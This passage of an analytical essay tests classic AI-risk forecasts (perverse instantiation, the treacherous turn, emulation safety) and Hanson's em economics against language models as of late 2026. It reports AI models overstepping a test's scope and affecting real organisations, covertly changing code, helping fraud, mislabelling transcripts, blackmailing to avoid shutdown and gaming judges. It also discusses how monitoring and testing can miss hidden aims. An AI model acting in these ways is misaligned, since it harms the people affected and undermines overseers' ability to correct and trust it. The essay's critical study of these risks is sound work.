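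Outsiders can see only part of this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Close competition makes a secret lead hard to keep, but it also gives companies a reason for secrecy. If an intelligence explosion begins out of public view, it will probably be inside a well-known company.

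In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler stressed that his picture of many AI services added to the older worries rather than replacing them. He thought dangerous superintelligent agents could still emerge "with relative ease" in such a world. A cheap brain-like design of the kind Byrnes expects would also make the small-laboratory scenario plausible again.

### Wishes that a machine takes literally

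Perverse instantiation is Bostrom's term for a machine achieving its stated goal in a way its programmers never intended. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers changed the goal to making people happy, the machine might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

Bostrom thought that by the time such a machine could operate on people's faces, it would know perfectly well what its programmers had meant, but would still pursue the goal as they had written it. The mistake would happen at the beginning, when the programmers had to write a goal for a machine that didn't yet understand human language. This is why value loading, the problem of getting human values into a machine as its goals, looked so hard.

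Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), explained why programmers could not just tell a seed AI to become friendly once it was clever enough to understand what that meant. They would have to code that instruction too, and nothing in the seed would represent what they meant by "friendly".

Bostrom considered four ways to give a machine acceptable motives. Programmers could write out the values or rules in full (direct specification). They could limit what the machine would want to interfere with (domesticity), though he had pointed out that even a machine meant to make exactly ten paperclips might cover the universe with computers. They could give it a procedure for working out what people value (indirect normativity), or they could start with a mind that already had decent motives and make it more intelligent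 (augmentation).

In December 2014, members of an online reading group discussed these methods. One asked whether a machine could read books like *Superintelligence*, understand what friendliness was, and then be friendly. Another suggested giving a machine a lot of data and hoping that the simplest model that fit it would be a good model of human values, though this reader didn't trust the method. Both ideas were close to how language models came to represent human values, but they came up in a discussion of how to control AI, not how to build it.

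Value loading was so hard in the classic forecasts because developers had to give a system goals before it understood human concepts. A language model learns what people mean by "friendly" in pretraining, before its developers try to give it any goals. They can then state what they want in English, and the model can already explain the difference between a cheerful person's smile and one fixed in place by paralysis.

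### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett thought this should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he distinguishes three achievements. A machine understands human values if it can work out what people want. Its builders have specified those values if they have an explicit function that scores any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. The machine cares about the values if it acts on them.

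Barnett accepted that people at MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding and had always thought it would be hard to make one care. He argued that they had also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4 had made it much easier. Developers could describe an outcome to the model, ask whether it was good or bad, and get a sensible answer that anyone could read.

Barnett cited several older examples in support. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. In a fable by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and she is thrown out of it. Barnett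 thought GPT-4 would make neither mistake, because it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that the argument had never been about knowledge. Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what it needed to know about values, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". One possible reason to expect trouble had been that humanity would be completely foreign to the AI, for example because it was "a mathematically simple seed AI" with very little exposure to people. Soares conceded that this reason does not apply to language models.

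Bensinger also conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early, before it could match people at science. Barnett suspected this was why they had thought specification so hard. If machines understood language only just before they surpassed humanity, it would be too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky had answered "Well said" to another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

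Other readers raised better points than who had said what. One observed that bad predictions lead a machine to correct its false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects its goals if they are wrong. Another thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked. Yudkowsky often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which GPT-4 cannot supply by reporting ordinary opinion. Barnett had an answer, because Yudkowsky had written that he would settle for an AI that merely doesn't kill everyone.

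Barnett has the better case on the history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which is a worry about specification. A later reviewer of Barnett's post similarly recalled that, around 2007, people in Yudkowsky's circle believed that only a superintelligence could turn human values into a convenient form, and that by then it would be too late.

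It is less clear how much safer this makes anyone. A model that answers moral questions well may still approve bad plans when a powerful search looks for plans it will approve, so perverse instantiation can return with a learned judge in place of a badly written rule. If the model mistakenly approves one bad plan in a thousand, a person who shows it ten bad plans has a 99% chance of seeing no mistake, but a machine that tries a million will find about a thousand that the model approves. DeepSeek met a mild version of this problem when its model learned to earn high scores from the judges without improving.

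A year later, Barnett restated his view more simply, saying that the old stories were about machines that follow an instruction rigidly to its logical extreme, while language models usually do what the user meant. That fits everyday use, but some incidents in 2026 look more like those stories. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

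Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and three others to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault also describes the broom. But in the other three incidents, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, so those cases partly reflect a false belief about its situation. According to Mowshowitz's account of Calvin's complaints, Anthropic had written to Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this claim.

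### A machine that behaves well until it is strong

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, cooperates better as it grows smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. Its good behaviour in tests would therefore be poor evidence of good motives.

Bostrom also described some less obvious versions. An AI that didn't care about its own survival might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way. The engineers who examined it would think they had learned something valuable and put more trust in its successor, which might share its goals. Another AI might not plan to deceive anyone. If its goal was to make its sponsor happy, it would give helpful answers, be charming and make money until it was intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

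All these versions assume an AI with a lasting goal. An engineered agent would have one because its programmers wrote it. A language model that has only been pretrained has no obvious lasting goal, and later training might or might not produce one.

In the discussion that followed his post, Barnett argued that this difference was crucial. He considered language models to be general AIs already, and thought their nice behavior was clearly not a strategy to build up strength. The general AIs in Bostrom's story were nice for that reason, so Barnett concluded that real models gave much better grounds for reassurance.

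Another participant also found it highly implausible that GPT-4 was waiting for a chance to take over, but largely because it wasn't clever enough to keep up the pretence. Good behaviour is strong evidence only if a hostile model would be likely to give itself away. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly hostile. If a hostile model would give itself away in half of all tests, five clean tests lower that chance to about 0.3%. If it would do so in only one test in a hundred, five clean tests lower the chance only to 9.6%. Barnett could reasonably draw strong conclusions about GPT-4, but those conclusions don't apply to a later model that is better at hiding things.

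Later models have also behaved worse than Barnett's description suggests, at least in simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe cases where leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what would happen later. In experiments a year earlier, some models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. These results count against the claim that models simply do what people want, but they don't fit the treacherous turn well, because an AI that was patiently scheming would not blackmail someone while it was still weak.

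The version in which the system aims to make its sponsor happy is harder to dismiss, because it requires no scheming. The system only has to find new ways to reach that goal as its abilities grow. Barnett's point about strategic niceness doesn't address this version.

His argument about values also depends partly on this dispute. He had explained that understanding human values is not enough, because a machine that understands them might lie about them or stay silent. A model with hidden aims could likewise give false answers about which outcomes are good, leaving its developers without a reliable value function.

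### What METR could establish about current models

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It says the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. If such misalignment did exist, it argues, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

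*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that report, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk was low on behalf of METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker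 than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and they kept their conclusions.

Their reasoning does not rule out a treacherous turn. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, that argument will stop holding as models improve. Only evidence about motives or safeguards would hold for longer, and they found those parts of the case weak. In March, METR (2026) had warned in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage that alignment test results might be weakened if a model knows it is being tested.

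Even misbehaviour that nobody tried to hide can be hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems. A fourth case was in transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but weaker evidence about a model that hides its actions, especially when the reviewer is another copy of Claude or a closely related model.

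### Whether text-trained models inherit the safety of emulations

Around 2010, people at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tentatively agreed that it would be safer if brain emulations arrived before engineered AI. One reason was that an emulation would have human motives, which people have long studied. Another was that an emulation accurate enough to work would probably also have roughly the right motives, so its builders would have less opportunity to trade safety for speed. A third was that the brain's untidy design might slow self-improvement.

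Supporters of emulation suggested a further safeguard. If a project uploaded a thousand carefully chosen engineers, psychologists and philosophers, and a few turned out to be dangerous, the others could stop them.

Critics replied that even a faithful emulation might be unsafe, because people often abuse power and even a kind person might change after becoming far more intelligent. Small errors in an emulation might also alter its character, as brain injuries sometimes do. Uploads that modified themselves to multiply faster might replace those that kept their human values.

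People can often recognise the faults of text-trained models, and knowledge of human characters helps to predict how a model will behave after a particular kind of training. But a text-trained model doesn't come from a single person whose life history could be checked. Its training text includes the words of saints, swindlers and fictional murderers, and developers have to bring out the character they want.

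In an emulation, the same detailed copy would carry both the person's skills and the person's motives. Language models inherit almost none of this link, so one can easily change without the other. A little training on insecure code changed the aims that GPT-4o expressed while leaving most of its abilities in place. A company under pressure can therefore release a capable model before it has finished work on the model's character, just as the makers of an engineered AI could.

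Trained networks are messy, and nobody can easily rewrite their weights by hand, but that doesn't offer much protection against rapid improvement either. Developers can improve the training method, add computing power and train a new network, and an AI that helps with research can speed up all of these.

The safeguard of a mixed population also fails if every machine runs the same model. Suppose each person or model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Among a thousand different people, about ten would be dangerous and the other 990 could oppose them. A thousand copies of one model share its character, so there is a 1% chance that all of them are dangerous. Using models from several companies would help, but less than using different people, because the companies train on much of the same text.

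Bostrom's category of augmentation describes the situation fairly well. Developers start with a system that has absorbed human concepts and perhaps some human dispositions, then make it more capable by rewarding results. The method's safety depends on how safe the starting character is and whether that character survives the later training.

### Problems that the old lists gave little reason to study

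The old scenarios focused on machines that ignore people, but language models also cause trouble by catering to what people like. If the people who rate a model's answers can't check the facts and tend to prefer the more agreeable answer, post-training makes the model more agreeable. It then flatters users and, in the worst cases, encourages the delusions that Soares described.

Bostrom's story of an AI built to make its sponsor happy came close to this problem. In the story, all goes well while the AI pleases its sponsor with good answers and a delightful personality, and the disaster comes later, when it puts electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom had no particular reason to ask whether a charming machine might harm its sponsor by agreeing with everything the sponsor said. Christiano's early work on approval came closer, since it raised the danger of proposals that only look good.

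Unstable personas were even harder to foresee from the old lists. A seed AI has one set of final goals and a strong reason to protect them from change. A language model can write in the voice of many characters, and a long conversation, an odd prompt or a little further training may bring out a different one. Its developers therefore have to ask which character will appear as well as what goals the system has. Someone in 2008 who had considered machines that learn from human writing could have raised this question without knowing about transformers, because human writing has many authors.

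Motivated reasoning, the other fault that Anthropic named in August 2026, also belongs to this group. A classic engineered agent calculates which action best serves its goal and doesn't need to persuade itself that the action is acceptable. People constantly persuade themselves in this way and leave a record of it in their writing, so a model could easily learn the habit from that text, although training that rewards success might also produce it. Motivated reasoning makes oversight harder because a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will find a plausible excuse where it might otherwise have found an openly stated plan.

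The text that models learn from now includes published warnings about treacherous AI, with descriptions of how such an AI would behave in a test. A designer who writes a seed AI's goals by hand doesn't have to worry about the influence of this text.

### The premises in December 2026

| Scenario | Premise from the picture of an engineered AI | Status | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small project builds a seed AI unnoticed | Ability comes mainly from a clever program that a few people can write and run | Fails for language models, which need huge amounts of computing and text; self-improvement inside large companies remains possible | A cheap new design that learns well without much computing, or a leading company that pulls far ahead in secret |
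| A machine carries out a wish in a disastrous way | Programmers must write the goal before the machine understands human words | Fails for ordinary requests; survives where a system searches hard for high scores or pursues a narrow task | Learned judges that stay accurate under heavy search, or frequent failures in everyday use |
| An AI behaves well until it is strong | The AI has a lasting goal and can hide it | Unsettled; METR's reassurance about current models rests mainly on their limited abilities | Reliable ways to detect hidden aims inside a network, or the discovery of such an aim in a deployed model |
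| Emulation is safer because its motives are known | Only a copied brain brings human motives with it | Partly fails, since text also passes on human concepts and perhaps some dispositions; models lack the close link between an emulation's skills and its motives | Proof that a model's character survives much more reward training, or that it breaks down |

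## Economies of copied people and economies of language models

Hanson based his forecast on brain emulation. He focused on what would happen to wages, firms and families if employers could copy a worker as easily as a file, and was less interested in a machine seizing control.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) guessed that designing an intelligent program might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. If so, computers might match the brain's power long before anyone could write such a program, and emulation might come first. He called the result an upload, and later an em. Most work would still need a human mind, so supplying one would make a lot of money.

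### How copying drives down wages

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who already runs on a computer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to start without her job, her spouse or her possessions, and she doesn't care whether more people like her exist, so she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living. If a lawyer's wages would more than cover the copy's basic needs, she agrees. The copy might even borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its earnings. She applies the same reasoning to each further copy until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept.

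Suppose that clients in one city spend $100 million a year on contract work whatever it costs, so that each lawyer earns $100 million divided by the number of lawyers. Running an em costs $5,000 a year in hardware, power and cooling. Anna wants each of her copies to have another $5,000 to live on, while Ben thinks $3,000 is enough. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | What happens next |
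|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | Anna and Ben both make copies |
| 2,500 | $40,000 | Lawyers with human bodies and mortgages begin to leave |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | Anna stops, but Ben continues |
| 12,500 | $8,000 | Ben stops |

Ben's copies end up with nearly all the work because he will accept the lowest pay. If the cost of running an em then halves, the minimum he will accept falls to $5,500 and the number of lawyers rises to about 18,200. Pay falls this low only if there are at least a few people like Ben, because a single family of copies could agree to limit its numbers and keep its pay up.

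In 1994 Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expected that once technicians had scanned 1,000 people who could compete for jobs, and had found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware. Ben's $8,000 is 1.6 times the hardware cost.

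Total output would meanwhile grow extremely fast, because factories in an em economy could make workers as well as machines. Today they can quickly make only more machines. Hanson cited 3D printers that could print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. He also noted that the economy had grown far faster after the rise of farming and again after the rise of industry, and that another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. His main scenario used a month, which means about 4,000-fold growth in a year, compared with a doubling time of about 15 years today.

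People who still had bodies could not earn wages in this economy, but they could own shares, land and patents. Hanson thought they could "stop working, yet get richer and richer" if they held a broad mix of assets and the law let lenders collect from uploads. Someone whose only asset was a law degree would do badly. Hanson advised people to diversify, and urged politicians to tax uploads and compensate people who lost out instead of banning the technology.

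### Caplan's robot-like workers

The main criticism from Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, was that Hanson often predicted what ems would do from what people usually do (Econlib, 2016). Employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group, and Caplan thought they would choose the most "robot-like" people they could find, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If so, most of Hanson's details about em society would be nearly the opposite of the truth.

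Caplan also expected ems to be slaves. In a later Econlib post (2016), he argued that the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that an employer can't tell how much they can do. Copying removes that difficulty because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them, see what they achieve, and then demand the same of every other copy.

Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias. He and Caplan agreed that competition would favour whoever was most productive. Hanson therefore took the most productive people alive as the best evidence, and the ones he knew were nothing like robots. He had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none had found that docile workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. Caplan had checked five random pages of the book and judged it 80% wrong. Hanson counted the same claims and got 63%, or 31% after excluding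 disagreements that came from seeing ems as robot-like.

He had two further answers on slavery. First, he pointed out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so unless somebody killed the first people against their will, they would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. Second, low wages would leave slave owners little to gain. In the example above, an owner who pays only an em's running costs makes up to $95,000 a year from each copy when lawyers earn $100,000, but at most $3,000 when they earn $8,000.

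That second answer is incomplete, because the owner could also use the $3,000 to undercut Ben. Free ems would keep the work only if they did it better than slaves, and Hanson's evidence that they would comes from human workers. He noted in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The history of human slavery is a reasonable guide to copied humans, but we can learn little from it about a worker whose character the employer can shape in training.

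### A worker who asks for no wage

Caplan's robot-like worker sounds much more like a language model than an em. Developers do not have to search the population for a humble workaholic, because post-training can make a model act like one. They also do not choose a particular person to copy, because they copy a trained model.

An em owns things and can bargain. Even Ben, who accepts less than anyone else, insists on $3,000 a year. A language model has no such minimum and no bank account. The literary scholar Ted Underwood observes in *The marionette theater of AI* that even AI agents that run their own social media accounts depend in practice on a human patron who pays for the computer.

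The lowest price for the work is therefore the cost of computing plus enough to recover the developer's training costs. Hanson expected something similar for ems. He compared a trained upload to software, which companies sell for well above the cost of another copy because the first was expensive to make.

Suppose a model can do a year of a lawyer's work for $500 of computing, and its developer spent $50 million preparing it for the job. At a price of $1,000, the clients in the example would buy 100,000 lawyer-years of work, and the developer would earn back the $50 million in one year. A rival with an equally good model could then push the price down towards $500, but neither company could charge so little for long and still pay for the next round of training.

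| Who does the work | Price of a lawyer-year | Lawyer-years sold | Where the clients' $100 million goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $100,000 | 1,000 | All to the lawyers |
| Ems | $8,000 | 12,500 | $62.5 million to hardware, power and cooling; $37.5 million to the ems |
| Language models | $1,000 | 100,000 | $50 million to computing; $50 million to the developer |

Real clients would change their spending if prices fell this much, but the last column would differ in the same way under other assumptions about demand. Hanson expected wages to take a larger share of the world's income in the em era, because ems are paid workers. When a language model does the job, nobody receives a wage, and the money goes to the owners of models and computers.

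The pressure on human wages in Hanson's model therefore applies to language models too, and so does his advice to own something besides the ability to work. In a 1994 footnote, he added that people should prepare in the same way in case AI came before uploads. In another footnote to the essay, he predicted that janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies but could write novels and do mathematics with even crude hands and senses. This order fits language models better than the one machine learning researchers gave in 2016, when they predicted that AI would be able to do laundry before it could write essays.

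### What a copy remembers

Under one of Caplan's posts, a reader named James Oswald asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished a task. An employer could switch on a chef, ask for a recipe and switch the chef off. Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers.

People use chatbots roughly as they would use Oswald's chef, and Hanson's answer points to the chatbot's main weakness as an employee. A copy of an em who has served a client for ten years remembers the client's habits, the lawsuit that went wrong and the partners' preferences. A copy of a language model can draw only on its training text and the user's prompt. Underwood compares agents that keep notes on the people they meet to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, relies on written reminders and, like the agents, sometimes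 fails to write things down.

One advantage of notes over memories is that they are easier to share. A company can give the same file of notes to every copy of its model, or combine the notes of a thousand copies into one file, whereas an em can give another em ten years of experience only by copying itself.

Hanson's ems also make short-lived copies of themselves. An em might split off a "spur" in the morning, give it a task and end or retire it by evening. He expected spurs to do most of the work in the em economy, many of them on tasks that felt to them about an hour long, because a worker who needs no evenings or holidays costs only a half or a third as much. Very large teams are the part of his scenario that has most recognisably come true. Developers now divide large jobs among temporary copies of a model, as OpenAI did with its 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

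He described a use for spurs that may suit language models even better. Two negotiating ems each put a spur into a sealed "safe". One spur shows the other its secret evidence, and the safe then releases only a yes or no. This lets an em prove "you would agree with me if you knew what I know" without revealing the secret. Two companies could do the same with copies of a language model if both trusted the model and whoever ran the computer.

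Hanson's forecasts about speed apply less well to language models. He thought the cost of running an em would be proportional to its speed over an enormous range, and that the typical em would think a thousand times faster than a person. A language model writes faster than any typist, but it has to finish each piece of text before producing the next, so extra computers can run more copies more easily than they can make one copy faster. Hanson also expected the first fast uploads to gain little from their speed, because their colleagues and the physical processes they managed would still run at a human pace. The same limit applies to language models.

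### Clans, retirement and loyalty

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expected the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name such as "John", to earn most of the wages. Members would trust one another more than identical twins do, so the clan would borrow money, take responsibility for its members' debts and bargain with employers. According to Reason's review of Hanson's book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a clan could have billions or trillions of members.

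A few companies' models may dominate the market as the leading clans do in the book, but copies of a model have no shared money to protect. Both sides in a divorce can hire the same model, and each copy will argue for whoever is paying. If one copy causes harm, the injured party has to seek compensation from the company or the user, since the other copies have no money to pay a fine.

Language models also have no equivalent of an em's retirement. Hanson thought an em would become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and lose its job to younger ems, then perhaps live on cheaply at a very slow speed. A language model with fixed weights doesn't degrade with use, even after a billion conversations, but its knowledge goes out of date, and the company replaces it.

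Ems would also bring loyalties with them, and this matters more for human safety. Hanson offered "a reasonable hope" that they would not rob or kill the humans who owned so much of their world, because they would rely on the same laws and banks and would have friends and relatives among them. Caplan was not reassured. Ems would live through about a hundred generations in one human year, and if each had only a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance over the year would be

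1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

In a reply that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016), Hanson said that a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry, and that he could say little about what would come after the year or two of the em era. A language model has no relatives to protect and no savings that depend on the courts, so if it respects people's property, that has to come from its training or from the controls around it.

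One mechanism Hanson described, selection among copies, could operate even if the copies were not persons. He expected something like natural selection among uploads, since lenders would pay to copy those who earned the most and minded hardship least. He suspected investors might speed this up by repeating experiments on an upload from the same starting point. Developers of language models do this routinely. For example, DeepSeek had a model try each question 16 times and reinforced the better attempts. Customers also select among models, because a company runs more copies of the ones they prefer. Developers therefore copy whichever models are profitable, and these may or may not be good for the people using them.

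### What Hanson has written since ChatGPT

In a March 2023 post on Overcoming Bias responding to the alarm over ChatGPT, Hanson wrote that he still expected the world economy to go through a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, and then to double every few months or faster. He no longer tied this forecast to ems. He thought the most likely cause was an economy dominated by AI, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms".

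Hanson compared the difficulty of controlling AI to the familiar cost of managers taking some of the benefits that should go to owners and customers. Managers tend to take more from people who are culturally distant from them. Human owners would be more distant from ems than from human managers, and perhaps more distant still from other kinds of AI. Even if this cost doubled or quadrupled, he thought, people would still have a rich and growing future.

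The comparison assumes that an AI that is not an em will be culturally further from humans than an em would be. A language model complicates this assumption because it has absorbed a great deal of human culture without ever having been a person. It may understand its owners' customs better than a kilo-em (an em that runs at a thousand times human speed) whose own society changes every week. Understanding those customs would not necessarily give it a stake in them.

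Hanson thought chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. A few days later he added a note about the claim that models trained to predict text would reach or exceed human performance, given enough data and hardware. He did not dispute the claim there, but said that level of performance would not be enough for foom. A system would also need to be very good at designing and testing new architectures, and even that would not guarantee success.

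By 2024 Hanson was discussing full human-level AI as a prospect for the next 60 to 90 years, according to the programme notes for his interview on the podcast Cognitive Revolution. The mathematics of 2026 makes that look very slow. Hanson could reply with a view he discussed in the same interview, that chess and other benchmarks are poor predictors of what AI will do in the economy. On that view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters little until it affects output and wages.

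Ozyrus (2023) argued in *Welcome to the decade of Em*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that the age of em had already begun through language models. In Ozyrus's view, Hanson had failed to anticipate transformers and programs such as AutoGPT, which let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. Ozyrus thought a firm could replace its marketing department with a fleet of AutoGPT "Ems" and one expert to check their work. Once the expert was approving everything unchanged, the firm could replace the expert too. Ozyrus expected the pairing of human workers with ChatGPT to last less than several years.

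The post is right that employers can buy copied labour without scanning anyone. But it uses the name "em" for workers that have no past, no savings and no say in being copied, which leaves out most of what Hanson's book is about. Its predicted timing also looks too early, because people in most offices were still working alongside AI three and a half years later.

### How quickly the economy could change

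Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, scarce materials and many other obstacles would get in the way, and that if ems were bad at any crucial task, ordinary people would have to do it at their usual pace. In another post for Econlib (2016), he said that the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI. Hanson answered that growth had already sped up more than fiftyfold twice, and that standard models predict much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers.

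The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) makes Caplan's objection more precise in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of a paper on AI and the economic future. Jones, who has since taken leave to work for Anthropic, models the economy as a chain of interdependent tasks in which the slowest tasks hold back the rest. If software does nine tenths of a building project instantly but people take as long as before on the last tenth, the project still takes a tenth of its original time.

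This matters more for language models than for ems. With a suitable robot body, an em could in principle do anything a person does, so an em economy might have no human links. A language model can draft the contract for a new bridge but can't pour the concrete. Jones expects weak links to delay the effects of AI, perhaps by decades, but not prevent them. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and he thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every link. At 5%, income would double in about 14 years, which is very fast by historical standards but far slower than doubling in a month.

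Evidence from 2026 fits slow and uneven change better than an explosion. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 people at the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. This is his opinion about one unusual office, and many of his former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it. Furman also pointed to trouble in "certain pockets of the labor market" and linked to research from Stanford, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. However, the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement".

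The comparison with ems is weaker for young workers. In Hanson's scenario, employers could train one promising em and copy it a million times, so they would need very few trainees. A firm that uses language models for its junior work may still need experienced people to direct the models, and people usually gain that experience by doing junior work.

These economic effects could all occur without machines that feel anything. But the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed gave median probabilities of 90% that conscious digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that they will exist by 2030 and 65% that they will exist by 2100. The experts thought machine learning was the most likely source of the first such minds, and many expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to grow rapidly after that. If they are right, somebody will have to decide whether ending a temporary copy at the end of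 the working day harms it. Hanson thought an em would regard this as choosing not to remember an afternoon, but an em could be asked before it was copied.
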